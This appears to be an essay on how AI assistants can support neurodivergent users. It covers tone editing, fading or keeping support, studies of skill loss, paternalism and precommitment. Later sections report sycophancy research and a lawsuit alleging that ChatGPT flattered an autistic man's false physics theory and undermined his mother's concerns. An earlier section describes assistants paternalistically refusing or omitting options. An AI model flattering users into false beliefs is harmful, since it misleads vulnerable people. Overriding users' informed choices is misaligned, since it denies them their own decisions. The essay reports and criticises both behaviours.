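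Daniel is least likely to take offence at this version, which might matter if he were a client or her manager. But she has thanked him twice for figures she can't use, and "seem to" expresses a doubt she doesn't have. In a more careless rewrite, she would ask him to take another look "when you get a chance", and she might not get the figures until Friday. Whatever the level, the assistant should check that the message still includes the wrong prices, the earlier mistake, the delay to the report and the deadline.

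The assistant could show her two versions, with a line about each, so that she can weigh these differences. For example, it could describe the middle version as "direct, keeps your wording" and the heaviest as "friendlier, but less certain about the error". Offering five would give her more to read and another decision to make. She might prefer to set a level for each kind of reader, such as spelling only for her team and the full office style for clients. If she asks only for a spelling check, the assistant should stop at the lightest level.

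### Teaching neurotypical people to adapt

With all three edits, the analyst still does the adapting. *NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) instead presents a simulation that trains neurotypical people to write more clearly and to take bluntness less personally. A user chats about a topic they like with an AI character who is direct and literal. A language model produces three versions of each message the user types, and the user picks one to send. In three of the four scenarios, two of the versions are unclear because they contain an indirect request, a figure of speech or an ambiguous emoji. In the fourth, the character says something blunt, and the user has to avoid replying as if it were rude.

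If the user asks "Is there a way to speed this up?", the character asks whether they want a yes-or-no answer or a list of methods. The program then explains how the question could mean either and suggests a clearer wording. Three autistic students who advised on the design recommended that the character ask what the user means instead of guessing. The researchers kept the word "autism" out of their instructions to the language model to avoid the model's stereotypes about autism.

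Twelve neurotypical people at an American university tested NeuroBridge, all but one of them aged 18 to 24. After going through each scenario twice, they rated their agreement with statements on a scale from 1 to 7. They mostly agreed that the simulation had helped them recognise differences in communication style (5.83 on average) and would influence how they communicated with autistic people (5.58). They agreed more strongly that autism can be seen as a social difference that others need to understand (6.42). The researchers did not ask about this view beforehand, so some participants may already have held it. Two had grown up with an autistic father or sister.

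Participants also agreed, at 5.33, that social skills training can benefit autistic people. This view is compatible with learning to adapt oneself, but some comments were more worrying. One participant thought the character's comprehension was "a bit below average", and others wondered whether the simulation underestimated autistic people's ability to understand emojis. A single literal-minded character can easily teach users a new stereotype. Using several characters with different styles, as participants suggested, would reduce this risk.

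The bluntness scenario was the least successful. Several participants did not find the character's supposedly blunt messages blunt, and reply options such as "What's with the attitude?" puzzled them. It was also the only scenario in which the feedback made people defensive. One participant felt that the feedback took away their agency and catered to the character's whims. Autistic users might recognise this complaint, since people have long given them similar feedback about their own messages.

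Participants found the training useful, but the study did not observe them in real conversations with autistic people, so it does not show that the training changed how they behave. Training colleagues also takes time, and the analyst needs her figures by Wednesday. In the meantime, Daniel could paste her original email into his own assistant and ask whether she is angry with him. The assistant could reply that she might be, but that the email can also be read as a plain statement of what is wrong and when she needs it fixed.

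## Deciding whether support should fade or stay

The analyst who has her assistant check an email to Daniel might learn from its comments how he reads her sentences, and stop asking after a few months. Or she might keep asking for the rest of her career. Teachers and therapists have tended to consider the first outcome a success and the second a failure, but many disabled people and disability scholars reject that ranking.

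### Teaching a skill and then withdrawing the help

In autism teaching, a prompt is any help that gets a learner to use a skill, such as a spoken instruction or a guiding hand. Teachers worry that the learner will come to wait for it. In *Addressing Prompt Dependency in the Treatment of Challenging Behavior*, Weyman, Imler and Kelly (2024) give the example of a prompt-dependent learner who turns on the light in a dark room only when a therapist says "Turn on the light," although the darkness should be enough. Missouri State University's *Avoiding Prompt Dependence* uses the term for a student's reliance on prompts in tasks the student has already mastered.

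To prevent this, teachers fade their prompts, usually by one of the procedures below. The last column shows how an assistant could copy them.

| Procedure | In the classroom | With an email |
|---|---|---|
| Most-to-least | The teacher starts with the strongest prompt the learner needs and weakens it over time | The assistant writes whole drafts at first, and later only comments on the user's own |
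| Least-to-most | The teacher starts with the weakest prompt, waits 10 to 30 seconds, and strengthens it if nothing happens | The assistant asks who will read the email, then suggests a sentence, then offers a draft |
| Time delay | The teacher keeps the same prompt but waits longer before giving it | The user writes alone for five minutes, then for ten, before the assistant comments |

Sam (2024), in *EBP Brief Packet*, counts 133 single-case studies and seven group studies that support prompting for autistic people. A single-case study compares the behaviour of one person, or a few, with and without the teaching. The learners ranged from babies to 22-year-olds, so the evidence stops at about the age when many people start office jobs.

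There is much less research on which way of fading works best. *Establishing Functional Communication Responses and Mands*, a 2026 review, found time delay in 68.2% of applications of functional communication training, which teaches people to ask for what they want instead of hurting themselves or others to get it. But its popularity doesn't show that it works better than the alternatives. Weyman and colleagues cite an experiment by Gorgan and Kodak with three people who did tasks such as laundry only when someone prompted them. Waiting longer without a prompt worked best for one person, and better rewards for unprompted work suited another. For the third, waiting longer worked as well as gradually shortening the spoken prompt.

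Fading can also go wrong. Weyman and colleagues worked with an autistic 16-year-old who has an intellectual disability and speaks little or not at all. She injured herself to get toys, so therapists taught her to press "Toys, please" on an iPad, prompting her after longer and longer delays. Once they had faded out the prompt, she stopped asking for anything. The therapists brought the prompt back and compared four treatments, and eventually she asked without prompting and stopped injuring herself. A company that measured independence by how rarely people asked for help would have counted it as progress when she stopped asking.

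The term "prompt dependence" doesn't describe most assistant use well. An analyst who asks an assistant to check a draft has started the task herself. The term fits reminders better, because a man who takes his medication only when his phone buzzes is waiting for a prompt. But few people would object to his reminder, so prompt dependence alone can't be enough reason to withdraw support.

### Objections to behavioural training

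These procedures come from applied behaviour analysis (ABA), which teaches skills in small parts and rewards correct responses. Many autistic advocates oppose ABA. Ole Ivar Lovaas, who developed an influential early programme at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to make autistic children indistinguishable from other children, and his team punished some behaviour with slaps and electric shocks. Most practitioners now reject such punishments, but advocates object that the training still teaches compliance and masking, and that adults choose goals that suit adults.

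In a 2018 survey by Henny Kupferstein, 46% of respondents who had been through ABA met a threshold for post-traumatic stress symptoms. Critics faulted the recruitment and the wording of the questions, and a survey of this kind can't establish that ABA caused the symptoms. But the objection about who chooses the goals doesn't depend on that figure.

In one of Scarlett's four treatments, a therapist waited 15 seconds and then guided her finger to the button. The therapists tried this because she avoided social contact, and they expected her to press the button herself rather than be touched. Her parents had agreed. This is hard to reconcile with respecting her preferences, but she was hurting herself badly enough to wear a helmet, and being able to ask for her toys gave her some control.

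An assistant built on the same principle would make its help unpleasant so that people stopped asking for it. Slow answers and tiresome questions would reduce use, and a company could mistake the drop for independence. An adult who wants to fade support should choose the goal and be able to stop the process.

The case for withdrawal also depends on the learner eventually managing alone. ADHD often lasts for life, and in the NeuroPage trial stroke survivors tended to slip back after their reminders ended. Even when practice works, it takes effort, and the time the analyst spends on the tone of her emails leaves her less for the analysis her employer pays her to do.

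### The case for lasting support

Some support doesn't need to fade, just as an optician doesn't weaken a customer's lenses each year to train their eyes. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a study in which a dyslexic student asked how much spelling anyone should still learn when an AI system can correct the errors. This is a sensible question for someone who has had years of spelling lessons and improved little.

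The comparison with glasses works best for support that gives people access to a task, such as reading a long report aloud. It works less well when the assistant does the part they wanted to learn. Glasses let a person practise reading, whereas an assistant that writes every email takes away their practice at writing. Unlike glasses, an assistant can also invent facts, and its provider can change it overnight without telling anyone.

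In *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design* (2018), Cynthia Bennett, Erin Brady and Stacy Branham object to treating independence as the only goal of assistive technology. Everyone relies on other people and on tools, often several at once, but people notice the help only when a disabled person receives it. For example, a director whose secretary keeps the diary isn't expected to phase out that support. Bennett and her co-authors also point out that disabled people do much of the work that makes help succeed, and they offer interdependence as a complement to independence, which many disabled people fought hard to win.

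This argument is a convincing answer to the view that reliance is shameful in itself, but it helps less in choosing between kinds of reliance. The relationship between a user and an AI company is also very lopsided. The director's secretary would notice being mistreated and could resign, leaving the director to find another one, whereas the analyst can only complain or leave if OpenAI changes ChatGPT.

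Pea stresses that a tutor who scaffolds keeps adjusting the help, and treats fading as part of what scaffolding means. If nobody intends to withdraw the help, Pea would call the arrangement distributed intelligence, in which the person and the tool do the task together. Both can be legitimate, but they need different evidence. A company that sells an assistant as a way to learn to plan should show that its customers later plan better on their own, while one that sells a planner only has to show that the plans work.

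The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers go further in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while his counterpart Inga recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. They add that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person.

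Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that using an object constantly doesn't make it part of one's thinking. Whoever is right, Clark and Chalmers's conditions help sort kinds of support. Otto always has his notebook, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure this last condition is necessary. A calendar that the analyst fills in herself can meet all four. An email that an assistant has just written doesn't meet the last condition, because she has never considered its contents, and she would be unwise to trust it as readily as Otto trusts his notes.

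### Unaided performance after AI help ends

People who defend lasting support still need to know what it does to their skills. In the best-known experiment, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), high school students practised maths with or without GPT-4. Nearly 1,000 students at a large school in Turkey took part, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group had a tutor that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, another had one that gave hints, and a third had neither.

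Practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary version than without AI, and 127% higher with the hints. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. The hints largely prevented this loss, but students who had used them did no better than those who had never had AI.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three shorter experiments with American adults online. About half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar that could give them correct answers, then lost it without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, on fractions, these participants skipped 20% of those last problems, compared with 11% for people who had worked alone throughout.

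That experiment was flawed because the researchers excluded people who couldn't solve a few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. A second experiment used an unaided pretest instead. The gap in scores shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, though it was in a third experiment, on reading comprehension. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so some may simply have been annoyed at losing the sidebar.

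Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, published a trial in which 52 mostly junior software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance, but did worse on a quiz minutes later.

An experiment at Middlebury College suggests the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a topic such as gene editing and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI did better on a test they took afterwards without it. They were still ahead a week later, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The table shows the percentage of questions participants in these experiments answered correctly without AI.

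| Task | People | AI earlier | No AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |
| Programming library | 52 | 50% | 67% |
| New topic, same day | 211 | 64% | 56% |
| New topic, one week later | 205 | 54% | 50% |

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average benefit from AI of 0.19 standard deviations, so the common claim that AI makes people worse at things is too simple. How people use it seems to matter a lot. In Liu, Christian and colleagues' second experiment, people who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The participants chose how to use the AI, though, so those who asked for hints may have been more interested in fractions to begin with.

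Better evidence comes from six experiments, collected by Contractor and Reyes, that randomly assigned people to different ways of using the same tool. In four of the six, steering people to do more of the work themselves raised their later scores.

Few of these studies follow anyone for long. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes one by André Barcaui in which students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), earlier access to AI raised students' homework scores on mathematical proofs but had no detectable effect on their next exam scores.

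Nearly all of this concerns people learning something new, and less of it covers whether people lose skills they already have. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of them before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

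None of the trials appears to report results for neurodivergent people separately. A group of 1,000 students surely included some with ADHD or dyslexia, but we can't tell how they did. The closest evidence comes from *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026), in which students with more attention problems reported greater relief from feeling incompetent after using AI. The study relied on students' ratings of their own experience and didn't test them without AI.

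This gap matters because in the trials, people who use AI fall behind people who do the work unaided and learn from it. The man with the late tax return had been avoiding it for seven months, so if his assistant gets him through it, he misses no practice and may learn something about the form. The analyst already writes emails, so she would lose practice by handing them over. But if losing AI makes people give up sooner, the effect could be worse for someone who already struggles to start. We can't tell from the trials which of these matters more.

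### Making users outline the task first

Ma and colleagues worry that if autistic users hand over planning to an assistant, temporary support will become a "permanent prosthetic" and these users will lose the ability to begin tasks alone. They propose that assistants make these users outline a task before helping, which they call beneficial friction. They present this as future work and have not tested it.

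Research on learning gives the proposal some support. Fan describes "desirable difficulties", the finding that learning often lasts longer when practice feels harder because people have to recall things and correct their own mistakes. Someone who outlines a report before asking for help at least practises outlining.

But one of the posters they quote valued ChatGPT because it made the start for them. A compulsory outline would require that person to start alone before getting any help, so the quality of the later help would hardly matter. "Prosthetic" is also a strange word for a danger, since people who use artificial legs seldom regard them as a failure to restore the original ones.

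Effort helps only if it leads the learner to produce something. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues with 329 students, in which some got direct instructions for improving their work and others got only reflective questions. The students with direct instructions had about three times the odds of revising anything. A person whose mind goes blank under questioning would probably do even worse with an empty box headed "Outline your task".

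An assistant could ask for less planning by showing a five-line outline with one step missing for the user to fill in, or by letting the user finish the report and then asking what they would do first next time. Either approach leaves some of the planning to the user without making it a condition of getting help. The proposal deserves a trial as an option for people who have said they want to plan better, provided the researchers also count the people who leave at the outline stage. Requiring it of all autistic users would be paternalistic.

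### What a person would endorse on reflection

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person "would endorse on reflection" relying on it in that way. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can supply the code. Claude should act differently if the person has said they want to improve, or if it can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about their having other sources.

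The test is better than a general preference for fading or for lasting support because it can give opposite answers for two people with the same diagnosis. But it is harder to apply, because the word "would" refers to a judgment that the person may never have made, and the model has to guess it from a few messages. The model's developer also earns money when people keep using it. Under the constitution, Claude should not foster reliance for its own sake, but users can't easily check whether commercial interest influenced a guess. Wherever possible, the user should make the judgment, and the assistant should ask before acting on a guess that she needs to be weaned off some form of support.

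The analyst's answer also depends on when she gives it. Late at night, with a report due, she will agree to anything that gets the email sent, but on a quiet Sunday she may wish she had learned to write it herself. Neither answer is more truly her considered view than the other, although the Sunday one is probably a better basis for a plan that lasts several months.

People are poor judges of what a tool does for them until they have tried it. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI affected their scores on a test a week later. Students who had not been allowed to use AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points. Those who had been allowed to use it estimated a gain of 3.0 points, close to the measured effect of 3.9. This suggests asking the analyst about email help after she has spent a week with it and a week without it.

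Reflection can mislead people too. Someone who has been told since childhood to try harder may feel obliged to give up a reminder that works. A person who has often heard that their emails are rude may endorse having an assistant rewrite all of them, even if half were fine. An assistant can't undo that history, but it can ask neutrally whether the person wants to keep the support. "Are you ready to manage without this?" is not neutral, because it presents managing without help as the grown-up answer.

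### When a company withdraws the support

A person can keep all their skills and still be harmed by losing a tool. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested, and within days the company restored the older model for paying subscribers. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that share could be several hundred thousand people.

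Huiqian Lai studied 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some people had built their work around the model, and others were attached to it as a companion. Lai found that a large part of the anger came from being given no choice. Autistic people and people with ADHD were among those who objected publicly. Some wrote that GPT-4o had helped them organise their thoughts or calm down, and that its replacement felt colder.

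Nobody appears to have counted how many neurodivergent users lost something important, and people who moved to the new model without trouble had no reason to post. Some campaigners also cited neurodivergent users tactically. TechCrunch quoted one who advised others to answer critics by mentioning that AI companions help autistic people and trauma survivors. OpenAI also had reason to retire GPT-4o, which was prone to flattery that can be dangerous for someone in a crisis. Even if OpenAI was right to withdraw the model, removing it overnight gave people no time to adjust, and two weeks was not much for anyone who had spent a year building routines around it.

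Fading is a poor remedy for this risk. Suppose the analyst would need ten extra minutes on each of 120 emails, or 20 hours in total, before she could write comfortably alone. Suppose also that she loses her assistant once every two years, and each loss adds five hours to her work. She would need eight years to recover the time she spent practicing. Saving a page of her own best emails might take an hour and prevent most of the delay. These figures are invented, and the conclusion changes if she wants the skill anyway or if losing the help would be much more serious.

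For support that is meant to stay, a backup is usually the better protection. The user can keep a short description of what works for her, such as "Show me two versions and say what changed", outside the product, and test it once in another assistant to see whether the results are similar. Companies can let people export their instructions and saved preferences, and keep the old model available alongside the new one for a few months. An export file can't fully preserve how a particular model answers, so some people will still lose something they valued.

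### Choosing what to fade

An assistant can settle most of this with three short questions. It should ask them separately for each kind of support, and only once that support has become a habit.

- "Do you want this done, or do you want to get better at doing it?"
- "What would happen if I stopped working tomorrow?"
- "When should we look at this again?"

If the user wants only the result, the support stays, and the answer to the second question determines what backup it needs. If she wants the skill, she and the assistant agree on how to fade the help and on a sign that they should stop fading it. If she doesn't know, the assistant should keep the support as it is and ask again at the review. It should also accept "both" as an answer, since a person may want to learn to write reports and still need the current one finished by four o'clock.

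Suppose the analyst also has her assistant prompt her ten minutes before each meeting. She wants to be in the room on time and has no interest in learning to remember meetings without help. If the assistant failed, she might miss a client meeting, so it copies each meeting into her phone's calendar, which has its own alarm. She and the assistant will review the prompts in a year, or sooner if she changes jobs, but she may keep them until she retires.

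She answers differently about email. Checking every message to her team takes 20 minutes a day, and she would like to trust her own judgment. She still wants full help with client emails, so she and the assistant fade only the help with team emails, over six weeks. For the first two weeks, she writes each draft and marks any sentence that Daniel might misread before she sees the assistant's comments. For the next two, the assistant comments only if she has left out a fact or a deadline, or if a sentence could cause real offence. After that, it checks spelling when she asks.

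One trial gives some reason to expect this to work. Fan describes an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. But the analyst may not want to sound more empathic by other people's standards. She wants Daniel to understand which figures are wrong and when she needs new ones, so she should judge her progress by whether he sends them.

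The plan needs to let her return to more support. On a bad day she can ask for a full rewrite without restarting the six weeks or explaining herself. If she starts leaving drafts unsent, the assistant should offer the old level of help again, since an email she is afraid to send is worse for her than one the assistant has checked. At the review she might decide that she is happy to write to Daniel unaided but wants the comments back for emails to her manager.

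## Handling choices the assistant thinks are mistaken

Suppose the analyst decides at her review to send every email unchecked, including those to clients, and her assistant expects that a blunt one will lose her an account. The assistant may well be right, but she knows the clients and will live with the result, so it should still help her and at most mention the risk.

### Checking a choice or overriding it

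In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man wants to cross the river, not fall into it. If the bridge is merely risky, the bystander should warn him and let him choose. Mill made exceptions for children, delirious people and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect.

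The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism means stepping in only when a choice is largely involuntary, perhaps because the person is misinformed or coerced, or just long enough to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism means overriding an informed and voluntary choice for the person's own good. Feinberg rejected hard paternalism and accepted soft paternalism, though he doubted that the soft kind counted as paternalism.

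If the man with the late tax return says he won't file at all, the assistant can ask whether he knows the penalty may keep growing. This is soft paternalism, and it ends when he says yes. If the assistant then mentioned the penalty every time he opened the app, it would be moving towards hard paternalism.

An assistant's paternalism is easy to miss because an assistant can't physically restrain anyone. But it can refuse to help, slant a comparison or leave an option off a list because the user "would only get overwhelmed". Leaving out the option fits Seana Shiffrin's account of paternalism well. She argued in 2000 that an act can be paternalistic without restricting anyone's liberty, if one person substitutes their own judgment on a matter that is properly the other's to decide.

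In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism, arguing that people make such predictable errors that forcing them to act differently can serve their own goals. She has laws in mind, such as a ban on cigarettes, and a legislature can gather evidence and debate the drawbacks before passing one. An assistant has only a few messages to go on, and nobody debates what it does in a private chat, so her argument gives much less support to paternalism by an assistant.

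Soft paternalism also has a weakness, which is that anyone who dislikes a choice can keep demanding more proof that it is voluntary. Feinberg thought, sensibly, that riskier and less reversible choices should meet a higher standard of voluntariness, but this gives critics a reason to keep raising the bar. Neurodivergent people are especially exposed to such demands because others can read an ADHD user's quick decision as impulsiveness and an autistic user's firm one as rigidity. Mill's exception for absorbed people, read strictly, would cover anyone with ADHD who is engrossed in a hobby.

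### Article 12 and supported decisions

The law has often let other people make decisions for disabled people, as when a guardian decides for an adult whom a court has found incapable. Article 12 of the UN disability convention challenges this practice. It recognises that disabled people have legal capacity, the standing to hold rights and make binding decisions, on an equal basis with others. It also obliges states to give them access to the support they may need to use that capacity.

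In supported decision-making, the person decides and others help, perhaps by explaining the options plainly or allowing more time. In Sweden, for instance, a personal ombudsman helps people with serious mental health problems deal with the authorities and acts only on the client's instructions.

Lawyers and psychiatrists disagree about whether anyone may ever substitute their own decision for a disabled person's. In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the UN committee that monitors the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities told states to abolish substituted decision-making. If nobody can discover what a person wants after serious efforts, the committee says decisions should follow the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences, not an outsider's view of their best interests. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues replied in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that an absolute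 ban could deny treatment to people in a severe crisis and so undermine their other rights. Canada and Australia declared when they ratified the convention that they understood it to allow substituted decisions in some circumstances.

Much of this dispute is about what counts as a person's will. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has pointed out that someone's present preferences can conflict with their more lasting will, as when a person who has always wanted treatment refuses it during a psychotic episode. The committee's formula includes no rule for which to follow in that case.

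Article 12 binds states, not OpenAI, and an assistant has no legal power to decide for anyone. The article's model of support still suits an assistant well, since it can explain options and draft letters. The article also requires safeguards against conflicts of interest and undue influence, an awkward standard for a product whose maker earns money when people use it.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 still allows people to make decisions on someone else's behalf, but two of its rules would make good defaults for an assistant. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise, or before taking all practicable steps to help them decide.

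### Dignity of risk

Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, popularised the phrase "dignity of risk" in a 1972 article. He wrote that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety", and objected to services that denied people much of ordinary life by protecting them from every everyday hazard, such as travelling alone.

The same idea applies to smaller risks. If the analyst sends a blunt email and a client complains, she learns something about the client that no assistant could have told her, and she may decide the client was being unreasonable. An assistant that softened the email without telling her would have kept her from learning this and judging the complaint for herself.

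Companies could abuse the phrase "dignity of risk" by using it to excuse a missing safeguard, on the grounds that users have a right to take risks. Perske was defending risks that people understand and want to take. A user who doesn't know that an assistant tends to agree with everyone has not chosen the risk this creates.

### Would the assistant intervene without the diagnosis?

One way to catch much of an assistant's unjustified interference is to ask whether it would do the same if the user had not mentioned a diagnosis. Suppose two people with no new job lined up each ask for a resignation letter to send tomorrow. The assistant writes the first letter and adds a line about notice periods, but it asks the second person, who has mentioned having ADHD, whether the decision might be impulsive. It has no evidence of impulsiveness except the diagnosis. The models that Wohn and colleagues audited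 often failed a test of this kind.

When deciding whether to raise a concern, the assistant should set aside the user's diagnosis and consider the other facts. If a user who is thinking of resigning says he has resigned on impulse three times and regretted it every time, the assistant can mention this, as it could to anyone who had said the same. If he takes a stimulant for ADHD and asks about a decongestant, it should warn him about the combination, because the warning is based on the medicine rather than his diagnosis.

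An assistant that lectured everybody about resigning would pass the test, because it would treat people equally, but it would still be overbearing. A uniform rule can also affect some people more than others. For example, a rule to interrupt anyone who sends 200 messages a day about one subject would mostly apply to people with intense interests, many of whom are autistic and perfectly well.

### When the morning and the afternoon disagree

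At nine in the morning, a man tells his assistant, "Do not let me drop this task." At three in the afternoon, he types, "Leave me alone." He is an adult of sound mind when he states both wishes, and the assistant can't fully obey the first without ignoring the second.

The case for following the morning instruction rests on what economists and philosophers call precommitment, which means restricting one's own later choices on purpose. In Homer's Odyssey, Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. The man likewise foresaw a moment like three o'clock and asked for help with it, and he gained little by making that arrangement if any protest cancels it.

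Some evidence suggests that precommitment works. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) offered 710 customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked their savings until a date or target they had chosen, and 28% accepted. After a year, average balances had grown 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in a control group.

An afternoon preference may also be short-lived. In a small study of childbirth published in 1984, Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked women at several points whether they wanted to avoid anaesthesia. Many preferred to avoid it beforehand, changed their minds during active labour, and returned to their original preference a month after the birth. The women had to bear the pain during labour, which is a reason not to favour the earlier preference just because it returned.

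Derek Parfit described a harder version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit land signs a document giving it to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he later begs her to. In middle age he begs her to revoke it. She may feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man she married, but the older man has to live with her refusal.

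At three o'clock, the man may also know something he didn't know at nine, such as that he has a migraine or that the tax office has given him an extension. Odysseus's sailors had an easier job because he had told them exactly what would happen, and the danger ended once they had passed the island. An overwhelmed autistic user may only be able to type "leave me alone", and another message could make things worse.

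People do not always choose their own restraints well. Anett John (2020) studied a savings contract in the Philippines in which customers set their own penalty for missing a deposit. More than half of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. Many had apparently set it too low to change their behaviour.

Psychiatry has the most developed practice. In a self-binding directive, sometimes called a Ulysses contract, a person asks to be treated during a future episode of illness even if they refuse treatment at the time. Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008. In a British survey by Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021), 82% of 565 people with bipolar disorder endorsed the idea, mostly because they knew their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Weaker documents that only record a person's wishes may also help. Mark de Jong and colleagues (2016) pooled four trials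 and found that such statements reduced compulsory admissions by about 23%.

These directives take effect when a clinician judges that a person has lost the ability to make the decision. A man who is tired of working on his tax return has not lost that ability, and his assistant couldn't assess him properly if he had. The directives are therefore a good model for writing terms down in advance but a poor one for overriding a refusal.

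The assistant should follow the man's afternoon message on whether to keep writing, and his morning message on what to say before it stops. It needs to agree the terms with him while he is still keen. It could reply at nine, "I'll check at two and at four. If you tell me to leave you alone, I'll mention Friday's penalty once and stop until tomorrow. Is that right?" He can change any part of this, including the number of checks.

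When he writes "leave me alone", the assistant answers, "I've stopped for today. You asked me to remind you that the penalty goes up on Friday." It doesn't ask a question, so he has nothing to reply to. If he types "stop", the assistant should leave out the reminder too. "Stop", or any wording that plainly means the same thing, has to work every time, without a waiting period or a request for his reasons. He can also use it to end the whole arrangement.

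The next day, at a time that suits him, the assistant can ask whether it should have stopped sooner, pushed harder or done the same. His answer gives a third opinion, formed when he is neither full of resolve nor fed up. If he wants more pressure, the assistant can add a check, but he can still stop. If he has dropped the return five times in a row, he probably needs a smaller task or help with the missing papers more than firmer messages.

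These terms are much weaker than physical restraint, and some users will find them too weak. Those users can ask a friend to sit with them, or use a program that blocks distracting websites until a set time. A friend's big advantage over an assistant is being able to see whether the person is lazy, ill or close to tears.

### How agreement strengthens a false belief

So far the man has understood his situation accurately. The risk is greater when a user bases a choice on a false belief that the assistant's own answers helped create.

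In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who got flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more. The conflicts were ordinary, so the experiments don't show that flattery causes delusions.

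Repeated agreement from an assistant could mislead even a careful person. Suppose a man gives his new theory of physics one chance in 1,000 of being right, and asks an assistant about it in ten different ways. He assumes that each "yes" is three times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. Ten yeses would then multiply his odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, making him roughly 98% sure. But suppose the assistant says yes to 95% of true theories and 90% of false ones. Each yes should then multiply his odds by only 1.06, and all ten by about 1.7, so he should still think the theory is almost certainly wrong.

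An assistant's real answers are worse evidence than this because they are not independent. Once the assistant has praised the theory, the praise becomes part of the conversation that shapes its next answer. A memory feature can carry that praise into later chats. The user's doubts may not help much, since asking "Are you sure?" only gets another answer from the same assistant.

### Jacob Irwin's lawsuit

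Jacob Irwin, an autistic cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin, is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over events that, by his lawyers' account, followed this pattern. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that he used ChatGPT as a work tool for about two years, then began discussing physics with it in April 2025. He came to believe he had discovered a way to travel faster than light, and ChatGPT praised the theory and told him it had survived rigorous testing. When he questioned how new the idea was, it allegedly replied, "You're what historical figures will study."

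The complaint quotes a note that ChatGPT had saved about him. The note lists "multiple major breakthroughs" and the founding of a new field as facts about his life, alongside his weight loss and the end of a five-year relationship. He allegedly sent 1,460 messages in two days in late May. When he said that a talk with his mother had grounded him, ChatGPT suggested that she didn't understand the importance of his work.

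His mother took him to an emergency department on May 26. The complaint says that he had no earlier psychiatric history and spent a total of 63 days in hospital between May and August, some of them involuntarily. It quotes a psychiatrist's diagnosis of brief psychotic disorder, "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". He also lost his home. Tech Justice Law's *Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* lists defective design, failure to warn and negligence among his claims. He wants damages and a court order requiring changes.

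No court appears to have decided whether any of this is true. His lawyers chose which chat excerpts and medical records to quote, and the diagnosis is one doctor's opinion about the cause. The complaint also has some inconsistencies. Its hospital dates add up to fewer than 60 days, and it gives his normal use as 10 to 20 messages a day in one place and five in another. These discrepancies don't undermine the main story, but a trial would examine details like these.

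The lawyers also rely on a "self-assessment" in which ChatGPT, at his mother's request, listed its failures, such as missing signs that he needed help. This is weak evidence because a model that agrees too readily with a man's ideas about physics may also agree too readily when his mother suggests it was at fault, and it has no special access to the reasons for its earlier answers.

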